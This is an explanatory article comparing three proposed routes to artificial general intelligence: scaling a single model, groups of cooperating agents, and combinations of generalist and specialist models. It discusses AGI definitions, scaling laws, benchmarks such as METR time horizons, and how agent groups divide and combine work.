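# Agent swarms and combined generalist and specialist models as proposed paths to artificial general intelligence

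## What the competing proposals are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. Most work towards AGI goes into improving a single general-purpose model, meaning one trained neural network with one set of learned values, called weights. There are two other proposals. The first is to have many AI agents work together, which supporters expect will let the group do what no member could do alone. The second is to combine general-purpose models with models that excel in one domain, such as medical diagnosis. Whether these proposals are alternatives to improving a single model, or only ways of using the improved models, depends partly on evidence and partly on how people define "AGI" and "a system".

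*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel.

### Definitions of AGI

Nearly every definition of AGI compares the machine with people, but the definitions differ on which people and which tasks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires the system to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. Both teams work mainly at Google DeepMind.

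In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measure AI against a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new memories, and give each 10% of the total score. To test these abilities, they adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57% overall and 0% for long-term memory storage.

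Other definitions are stricter. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition under which an AI must beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Two people who predict "AGI by 2030" may therefore mean very different systems.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid. Its axes are performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that level).

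| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | none |
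| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers, not the whole population. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" matches most older definitions best, and Genewein and colleagues adopt it as their own. But Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks belong on the test or what share of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also reports an objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the grid classes systems only as narrow or general. They prefer five grades of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Their objection applies directly to combined systems, because a team of a dozen specialists fits neither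 category.

The ratings are also three years old. According to Genewein and colleagues, models had passed human level in many respects by 2026 but still were not general enough.

People who scale one model hope to move a single system down the right-hand column of the grid. The alternative proposals combine several systems from elsewhere in the grid, either narrow ones with high scores or general ones with modest scores, in the hope that together they will form a better general system than any of them is alone.

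### Testing a model or testing a system

The systems tested on these scales are seldom bare models. Commercial systems surround the model with software that engineers call the harness, which provides instructions, web search, code execution, stored notes and sometimes the ability to call other models. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) cites a case in which a redesigned interface between agent and computer substantially raised the score on a programming benchmark while the model stayed the same. On this view, many published "model scores" are scores for a model plus its harness.

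Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, mostly for practical reasons. Developers often keep the inner workings secret, the parts may be hard to separate, and testing a model without its tools reveals little about how the product will perform. They add that the human brain has modules too. But they concede that a model would then seem to grow more intelligent each time somebody improved its harness, as though a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. A test of historical knowledge would also become a test of web search if the system could look things up. They say the people in the comparison group should at least have the same tools.

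Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of such help. They use the term "capability contortions" for arrangements in which a strength compensates for a weakness. Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Users can compensate for a model's inability to store new memories by loading whole document collections into a very large window, but this takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. Search tools similarly compensate for unreliable recall.

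The choice of definition matters a great deal for the two alternative proposals. Morris and colleagues hold that a definition should concern what a system can do and ignore how it does it, which would let a thousand cooperating agents qualify as readily as one network. Tomašev and colleagues say that one attraction of a group is that it can get around the limited context window of any one member. By the reasoning of Hendrycks and colleagues, that looks like another contortion, since no agent in the group has acquired a better memory. They also say that their standard is one educated adult, not the pooled skills of all educated adults. A large team of specialists could know far more than their definition requires and still fail it because its members' memory is too limited.

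Which test is better depends on the question. Testing the system is the better way to predict what a deployed product will do, but testing the model reveals more about what researchers still have to develop.

### Models, agents and two kinds of group

Suppose an investor wants a report on a company's finances. A model alone can write one, but only from its weights and the investor's message, so the latest quarterly figures will be missing or invented unless the investor supplies them.

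An agent is a running instance of a model with instructions, memory and tools that acts over many steps. In the loop Gu describes, software selects material from memory and the current task, the model reasons over it, a tool or subordinate agent carries out the next action, and a check determines whether the result is accepted. Without any change to the model's weights, an agent can search for a company's filings, read them, run calculations and correct its draft.

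The investor could also start ten agents that all run on one model. Each has its own context window and its own part of the work, so the group can read ten filings at once. But because the agents share the same weights, they have the same learned knowledge and are liable to make the same mistakes. A group of different models might include one that has been trained on decades of accounts and another that has been trained on legal documents, so the second may not repeat the first's mistakes. "Multi-agent system" is the usual term for both kinds of group, but arguments that hold for one often fail for the other.

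Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work, which overcomes the limits of a single person's time and attention, and to diversity, which comes from specialisation. Copies of a model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question whether copies with different instructions can also provide something like diversity. In today's AI groups, the "specialists" are often one generalist model given different instructions, and the gains often come from parallel work.

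The word "expert" also has a different meaning in the mixture-of-experts design, which many large language models use. These experts are parts of a single network, and they do not communicate with each other. Each token (the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a piece of a word) activates only some of them. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* that a selector chooses the experts within a single pass through the network, and that developers train the selector and the experts together. An agent, by contrast, can reason over many steps, use outside tools and send its work to another agent for revision.

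These experts also do not usually specialize in a human subject. Researchers have long disagreed about this, with some finding experts for broad fields such as biology or programming and others finding little specialization beyond surface grammar. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports an intermediate result, in which experts perform narrow operations, often within one domain. Experts early in the network join parts of words, those in the middle layers maintain syntax, those in deeper layers retrieve domain knowledge, and those in the last layers enforce formatting. One expert raises the likelihood of suitable continuations after words such as "and" or "or". A few resemble subject experts, including one that responds to patent and legal citations. When a mixture-of-experts model writes the investor's report, therefore, the active parts change from token to token, and no single accounting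 expert handles the balance sheet.

### The three proposals

Supporters of scaling a single model expect general ability to come from more parameters (the adjustable weights), more data and more computation in one network. A DeepMind team under Scott Reed wrote in 2022 that a generally capable agent "can be obtained through scaling data, compute and model parameters", a passage Liao and colleagues quote as the view they oppose. The record so far supports scaling. Genewein and colleagues credit it with the recent success of AI, and performance has often risen predictably with computation, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Fewer people now defend scaling alone. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach will not reach AGI without additions such as the ability to keep learning after training. Very large numbers of researchers are working on those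 additions, but they are still mostly adding to one general model. In the example, a single agent running on the best available model would find the filings, extract the figures, analyse them and write the report itself.

The idea that intelligence might come from a group is much older than language models. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent alone. His agents were far simpler than today's, each of which runs on a model that can already write and reason. Minsky's theory fits the parts of one large network about as well as it fits a group of networks, so it doesn't favor either approach.

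Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that individually fall short of it. Eric Drexler described a similar idea in 2019, presenting AI as a collection of services. Liao and colleagues go further and argue that systems of cooperating agents are necessary, because a single set of weights trained on very different tasks must be a compromise among them. However, their mathematics gives each agent its own parameters, so it does not apply to a swarm of copies of one model, which would all share the same compromises.

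Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, splits up the job. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts revenue and net income from those documents, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trend. Agent A then combines the results. They conclude that the group has a capability that none of its members has. That is true as they set up the example, but the agents differ largely in which tools they can use. A single agent with search, a document reader and a code interpreter could also produce the report. Making a convincing case for the group requires showing that it does the work better, faster or more cheaply than that single agent.

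The remaining proposal is to combine the breadth of general models with the depth of specialist systems. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) argue that scaling has made language models much broader, while their progress in special skills has been extremely slow. They propose to aim next for a "specialised generalist", a system that surpasses human experts in at least one task and keeps broad general ability. To produce the report, a general model might talk to the investor, plan the work and write the text, and leave the revenue forecast to a model trained on financial data. Developers could also train the forecasting skill into the general model, so that there is no second model. The proposal overlaps with the previous one when the specialists run as agents, but its proponents expect the gain to come from depth of training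 in a domain, and cooperation is only one way to use that depth.

### Reaching AGI and going beyond it

Writers on groups of agents make claims about two different goals, sometimes in almost the same words. Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of agents to a research institution that can take on problems too broad for any single polymath, and use this comparison to explain how agents below human level might together reach AGI. Genewein and colleagues make the same comparison for a later step, in which agents that each already have human-level ability together become an artificial superintelligence (ASI). By their standard, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time.

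Even a single paper can switch between AGI and superintelligence as its goal. In the full text, Liao and colleagues deny that scaling a single model is enough for AGI, but their version of that sentence in the abstract on the conference's website names "universal super-intelligence" instead. Zhang and colleagues more clearly present their specialised generalist as a milestone on the way to AGI, although it beats human experts at something from the start. Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaFold and AlphaGo as superintelligence because one superhuman skill is not enough.

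The two claims need different evidence. If human-level systems existed, millions of fast copies would very probably outdo any human organisation at much work, and Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would not amount to ASI. That reasoning assumes human-level members, so it gives little support to the claim that agents below human level can reach human level by cooperating. A weakness that every member shares, such as an inability to learn from experience, may remain however many of them work together.

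## Scaling a single model

Developers can scale a single model by giving it more parameters, more training text, more practice on tasks, and more time to reason before it answers. The agents and specialists in the other two proposals usually run on models already scaled in these ways, so those proposals have to offer something that the next scaled model would not.

### The pretraining scaling law

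Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token. They grade the predictions by their loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better prediction. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow. Two years later a DeepMind team under Jordan Hoffmann fitted a formula that researchers still use:

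L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the loss added because the network is finite, and B/D^b is the loss added because the text is finite. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

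The team's Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, a network penalty of 0.083 and a text penalty of 0.163 bring the total loss to 1.937. Doubling the parameters multiplies the network penalty by 2^−0.34, or 0.79, and doubling the text multiplies the text penalty by 0.82. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so either change doubles the computation.

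| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.937 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2× | 1.919 |
| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2× | 1.908 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 4× | 1.890 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 1.853 |

Halving both penalties would take nearly eight times the parameters and twelve times the text, or about 90 times the computation. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, found faults in the original fit. In their own fit to the same experiments, published in 2024, doubling the parameters and doubling the text are almost equally valuable. Under either fit, returns diminish steadily but never reach zero.

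The formula predicts loss, but nobody has a comparable formula for what a given loss lets a model do. A fall in loss from 1.937 to 1.890 lowers the model's perplexity from 6.9 to 6.6, meaning that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.6 equally likely tokens instead of 6.9. Small differences like this have separated models that could barely program from models that could do it well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity.

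### Adding parameters without using them all

An ordinary network uses every parameter to process every token, so a larger model needs more computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it can grow with a smaller increase in computation. Within a layer, a small selector scores each expert by comparing the token's current internal representation with a learned profile of that expert. Only the highest-scoring experts process the token. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score, and passes the result to the next layer, where another selector scores that layer's experts.

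DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, has 256 such experts in most of its layers, plus one that processes every token. Each token activates eight of the 256, according to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment on the design of recent open models. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses about 37 billion on each token, so it needs roughly as much computation as an ordinary network one-eighteenth its size.

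Such models are harder to train. If the selector happens to send most tokens to a few experts early on, those experts get the most training, improve fastest and receive still more tokens. DeepSeek's engineers counter this by adding a small bonus to the scores of underused experts until the load evens out. The design also saves less memory than computation, because the hardware must hold all the weights in case the next token needs them. But it has let developers keep raising N past the point where using every parameter would have been too expensive.

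### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

After pretraining, developers train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. This works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Models trained this way also learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, trying an approach, finding an error and starting again. Users can get better answers by paying for more reasoning tokens, with no change to the weights. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind.

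Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not reflect any of these gains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the following comparisons from that article. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

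Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, its pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, even though its models improved enormously. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that very large pretraining runs had become rare because reasoning offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. The loss then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this pattern is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement explains the pattern.

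An estimate for models with published weights falls between the extremes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on pretrained networks that were equally good at predicting text. Their general capability still rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open models overall (range 35% to 75%). On that evidence, roughly half of recent progress would have continued without better pretraining, although Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading commercial models.

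Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and other methods as mostly ways of "harnessing" it (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). He may be right in that reinforcement learning needs a good model to start from, since it can only strengthen successful attempts if some attempts succeed. But if intelligence means what a system can do, those other methods accounted for most of OpenAI's progress for nearly three years.

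### The bitter lesson

The general argument for scaling comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had eventually beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, researchers spent years encoding what masters know, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same happened in Go two decades later. Systems that learned from data also displaced speech recognition systems built on theories of the vocal tract and computer vision systems built on theories of edges and shapes.

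Sutton's explanation is partly that computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to work as though the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, building in human knowledge would be the obvious way to improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation a dollar buys has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for the past six decades, which compounds to nearly sixtyfold in ten years. A method that can use the extra computation will usually overtake one that cannot, even if it starts well behind. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem able to use more computation without limit.

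The essay generalises from cases that Sutton selected, and it does not say that the computation must go into one network. A thousand agents exploring different solutions are also a form of search. The lesson does count against multi-agent systems in which engineers specify the roles and order of work by hand, because those are human ideas about how to solve a problem. Some supporters of scaling therefore expect stronger models to make such arrangements unnecessary. Sutton himself disagrees with some of the people who cite the essay. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticised large language models for learning from human writing instead of from their own experience.

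### Where single models stand

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Human time serves as a measure of the task's difficulty, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

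METR originally estimated that models' time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

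These are essentially results for one agent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the standard procedure, in which a model works inside a scaffold (another word for the harness) and makes six attempts at each task, with no information shared between them. The scaffold is sometimes a commercial product such as Claude Code, which can start helper agents, so some results may involve more than one agent. METR also excludes work that people could easily split up from its long tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, whereas debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each repair exposes the next fault. The measure therefore concentrates on work where a swarm should have the least advantage.

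The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The difficulty of multiplying a horizon by a given factor also depends on its starting length. Statistician William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

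The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader, combining 37 benchmarks by item response theory. This technique from educational testing estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. In the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 scores 150 (August 2025) and GPT-5.2 scores 152 (December 2025). Progress seems to have sped up, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR found the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's in-house index, the source of the o1 and GPT-4.5 scores quoted above, uses the same method with different tests, so its scores are not interchangeable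 with Epoch's.

Most of the Epoch scores come from single models, though these often use a great deal of reasoning and, on some benchmarks, tools. The index also has no natural unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability has even steps, as a thermometer does, so ten points near the top may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten near the bottom. The index is good evidence that the newest models are better than their predecessors, but weaker evidence of how much the pace of improvement has changed.

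### How much comes from algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation it takes to train a model to the same ability. A technique that cuts this computation to a third counts as a threefold gain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic gains have been three- to sixfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes about 1.5-fold a year and higher spending about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these gains mean that "effective" computation has grown at least tenfold a year, with algorithms contributing roughly half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

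Kaplan writes that algorithms have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is up to 170 times the computation in the Chinchilla example, but less than most outsiders had assumed. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to discover and test algorithms.

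There may be no exact way to divide the credit between better algorithms and more computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, with the design it replaced. With about 10^15 operations of training, the Transformer was six times as efficient. With 10^17 it was 28 times as efficient, and the researchers extrapolate to about 91 times at the scale of 2017. Much of the gain that looks algorithmic therefore depended on having enough computation to run the algorithm at scale. This is not a problem for supporters of scaling, but it does mean that "scaling" no longer refers simply to making the same network bigger.

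### Doubts about scaling

Single models are most often criticized for having uneven skills. METR expects time horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks. The November 2026 evaluation included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models have also been improving on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level.

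The gap may be large in ordinary work as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses extrapolations, and METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and need less background knowledge. Still, the doubt about uneven skills has held up better than any other, and it is the one that supporters of specialist models most want to exploit.

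A more technical doubt concerns the cost of reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord studied the charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. Raising the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80% took either 100 times as much reasoning per question or, by Ord's estimate, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the first such increase because they started from almost nothing. By late 2025, some were spending about as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, so any further multiplication would also multiply their total training costs.

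If reinforcement learning had been the only source of progress, progress should have slowed. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for much the same reason. METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months still equals tenfold growth a year. This does not refute Ord's calculation, because by then OpenAI's pretraining was improving again and algorithms were becoming more efficient. Developers seem to have avoided the cost of relying on reinforcement learning alone by combining it with these other improvements.

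Developers may run out of text before they run out of money. Under the scaling formula, even an infinitely large network in the example above could not get below a loss of 1.853 without more text. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. That December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, since there is only one internet. Two years later, the shortage has not stopped progress. Developers can reuse text several times with little loss of value, and reinforcement learning uses tasks and the model's own attempts at them, which have no fixed supply. Pretraining loss at OpenAI even fell faster after Sutskever's warning than before it. But the period Epoch estimated has only just begun, and attempts at checkable tasks cannot easily replace writing about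 subjects where nobody can check the answer.

Many researchers have also doubted that scaling would be enough. For a 2025 report, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, progress has not stalled as some researchers expected, and even well-informed forecasters have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one model reached an estimated 12 hours, she considered this prediction much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

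But the survey asked about AGI, and models that outperform engineers at programming while failing to design a useful evaluation have not settled that question. It also asked about *current* approaches. If Kaplan is right that better algorithms drove most of the recent gains, the sceptics can fairly reply that progress needed new ideas, which researchers supplied. But the sceptics did not foresee how many of those ideas would go into improving one general model.

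## How a group of agents divides and combines its work

If a group of agents outperforms a single agent on the same model, the advantage must come from how the group divides the work and combines the results. Developers mainly use four arrangements: independent attempts, debate, an orchestrator with workers, and a shared workspace without a leader. These differ in how much information the agents share and who decides the final result, and large systems often mix them.

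### Why dividing the work can help

A single agent has one context window, and what it reads for one part of a job usually stays there while it works on the next. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of five independent subtasks. An agent that does them in order still has the text of the first four in its window when it reaches the fifth, which takes up memory and may confuse it. This also takes more computation, because a standard Transformer compares each new token with every earlier one in its window. Five equal subtasks therefore need about five times as many comparisons in one window as in five separate windows.

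A group can also finish sooner if its agents can work on different parts at the same time. If a tenth of a job must happen in sequence, ten agents can finish it about five times as fast as one, and adding more agents can never make it more than ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. In the investor's report, more agents would speed up reading the filings but not the planning or the final edit.

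Finally, a second agent can check the first one's work without having followed the reasoning that led to a mistake. Suppose a worker gets 20% of questions wrong and a checker misses 30% of those errors. Then 6% of the results contain an uncaught error. If the checker runs on the same model and tends to make the same mistakes, it might miss 80% of the errors, and the figure rises to 16%.

### Independent attempts

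In the simplest arrangement, every agent works alone on the same task, and a final step selects one of their answers. Epoch AI describes xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro as systems in which several instances solve the same task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 20%, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

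Even when one of the agents gives a correct answer, the system still has to identify it. A set of tests can check a computer program, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. No such test exists for a forecast of next year's revenue, so the system has to rely on a vote, a judging model or the agents' own stated confidence. A vote can pick out a correct answer that only a fifth of the agents gave, but only if each wrong answer came from fewer agents.

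Copies of one model often make similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a run in which 18 of 30 agents created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When the researchers asked the agents in another swarm to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then hit similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. The formula above assumes that attempts are independent, but if ten copies all fail on the same questions, running all ten answers no more questions than running one.

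### Debate

Debate lets the agents influence each other before they settle on an answer. In the method Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, each agent first answers the question alone. Each agent then sees the others' answers and reasoning, and revises or defends its own answer. After a few rounds, the system takes the answer the agents agree on, or the majority answer if they still disagree. The method is meant to help agents catch mistakes in each other's reasoning that they would have missed in their own.

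In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran multi-agent systems on 7,300 tasks, including medical questions, financial calculations and programming, and 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. They analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round, using language models to label the errors and human annotators to check a sample of 200. In 94.9% of the failed debates, the agents did not recover from an error, often even though a correction or better evidence had come up in the discussion. In 83.4%, something went wrong in how they reached agreement.

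These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison, because they leave out debates that recovered from all their errors. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 successful debates, without telling the labelling model the outcomes. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Mistakes in reasoning occurred in 35% of the debates in each group. But premature agreement occurred in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones, and a wrong framing of the question persisted through the discussion in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

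Much of the damage happened in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer from a minority. Giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The agents ran on open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, well below the best available in 2026, so stronger models would probably fail less often.

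Groups of agents still struggle to combine what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual members. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so dividing the facts brought no benefit, and discussion only partly made up for the lost accuracy. Psychologists have found the same weakness in human groups, which tend to discuss what everybody already knows.

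### An orchestrator and its workers

When one agent acts as orchestrator, the agents do not need to agree, because the orchestrator makes the final decisions. Anthropic's Claude Research, launched in 2025, works this way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyses the user's request, devises a strategy and launches several sub-agents that search in parallel. Each sub-agent returns condensed findings, which the lead agent uses to write the report.

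Epoch AI reports that, on Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent while using 3.75 times as many tokens. The extra tokens may explain much of the gain, but one agent could not easily have used them because they would have had to fit into one context window.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the arrangement suits work with many parallel parts, more information than one context window can hold, and many complex tools. It said the arrangement works poorly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, as in most programming tasks. Epoch AI was more optimistic. It judged that most economically valuable tasks would divide well enough, but called the actual share an open problem.

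The arrangement can fail whenever one agent hands work to another. A vague assignment may lead two workers to do the same search while nobody does a third. Each worker also summarizes its findings according to its own assignment, so it may leave out a detail that matters only in combination with another worker's findings. If one worker reads that a company has changed its accounting method and another reads that revenue jumped that year, neither has reason to connect the two. An error in the lead agent's plan can also spread to every agent working from it. Yubin Kim and colleagues have measured this kind of error amplification.

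The lead agent's context window also limits the size of the group. If 100 workers each return 2,000 tokens, the lead agent must read 200,000 tokens before combining them, which would nearly fill the context windows of many current agents. Developers can add a layer of agents between the workers and the lead agent, but then each finding passes through another summary. Early systems relied on engineers to specify the workers' roles and how many to start. Epoch AI predicted that training would replace such instructions, and the Chinese company Moonshot has since trained an orchestrator for its Kimi Agent Swarm.

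### A shared workspace without a leader

Agents that can see each other's work may not need an orchestrator to assign it. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early case from February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a processor. They worked in a shared repository managed by Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code. According to InfoQ (2026), an agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a particular folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation exposed the collision and one of them had to choose a different task. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, the agents had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

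Lock files prevent duplicate work, but they do not pass on what an agent has learned. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) added a shared store of notes for agents working on the same question. When an agent's context window reaches a set limit, a separate model condenses the latest stretch of work into a note on what the agent established, tried or ruled out. The note replaces the original text in that agent's window and becomes available to the others. Another agent can then ask for the full record, stating what it wants to know, and the model writes an answer to that request. Agents can therefore avoid one another's dead ends while they are still working, which they could not do in independent attempts.

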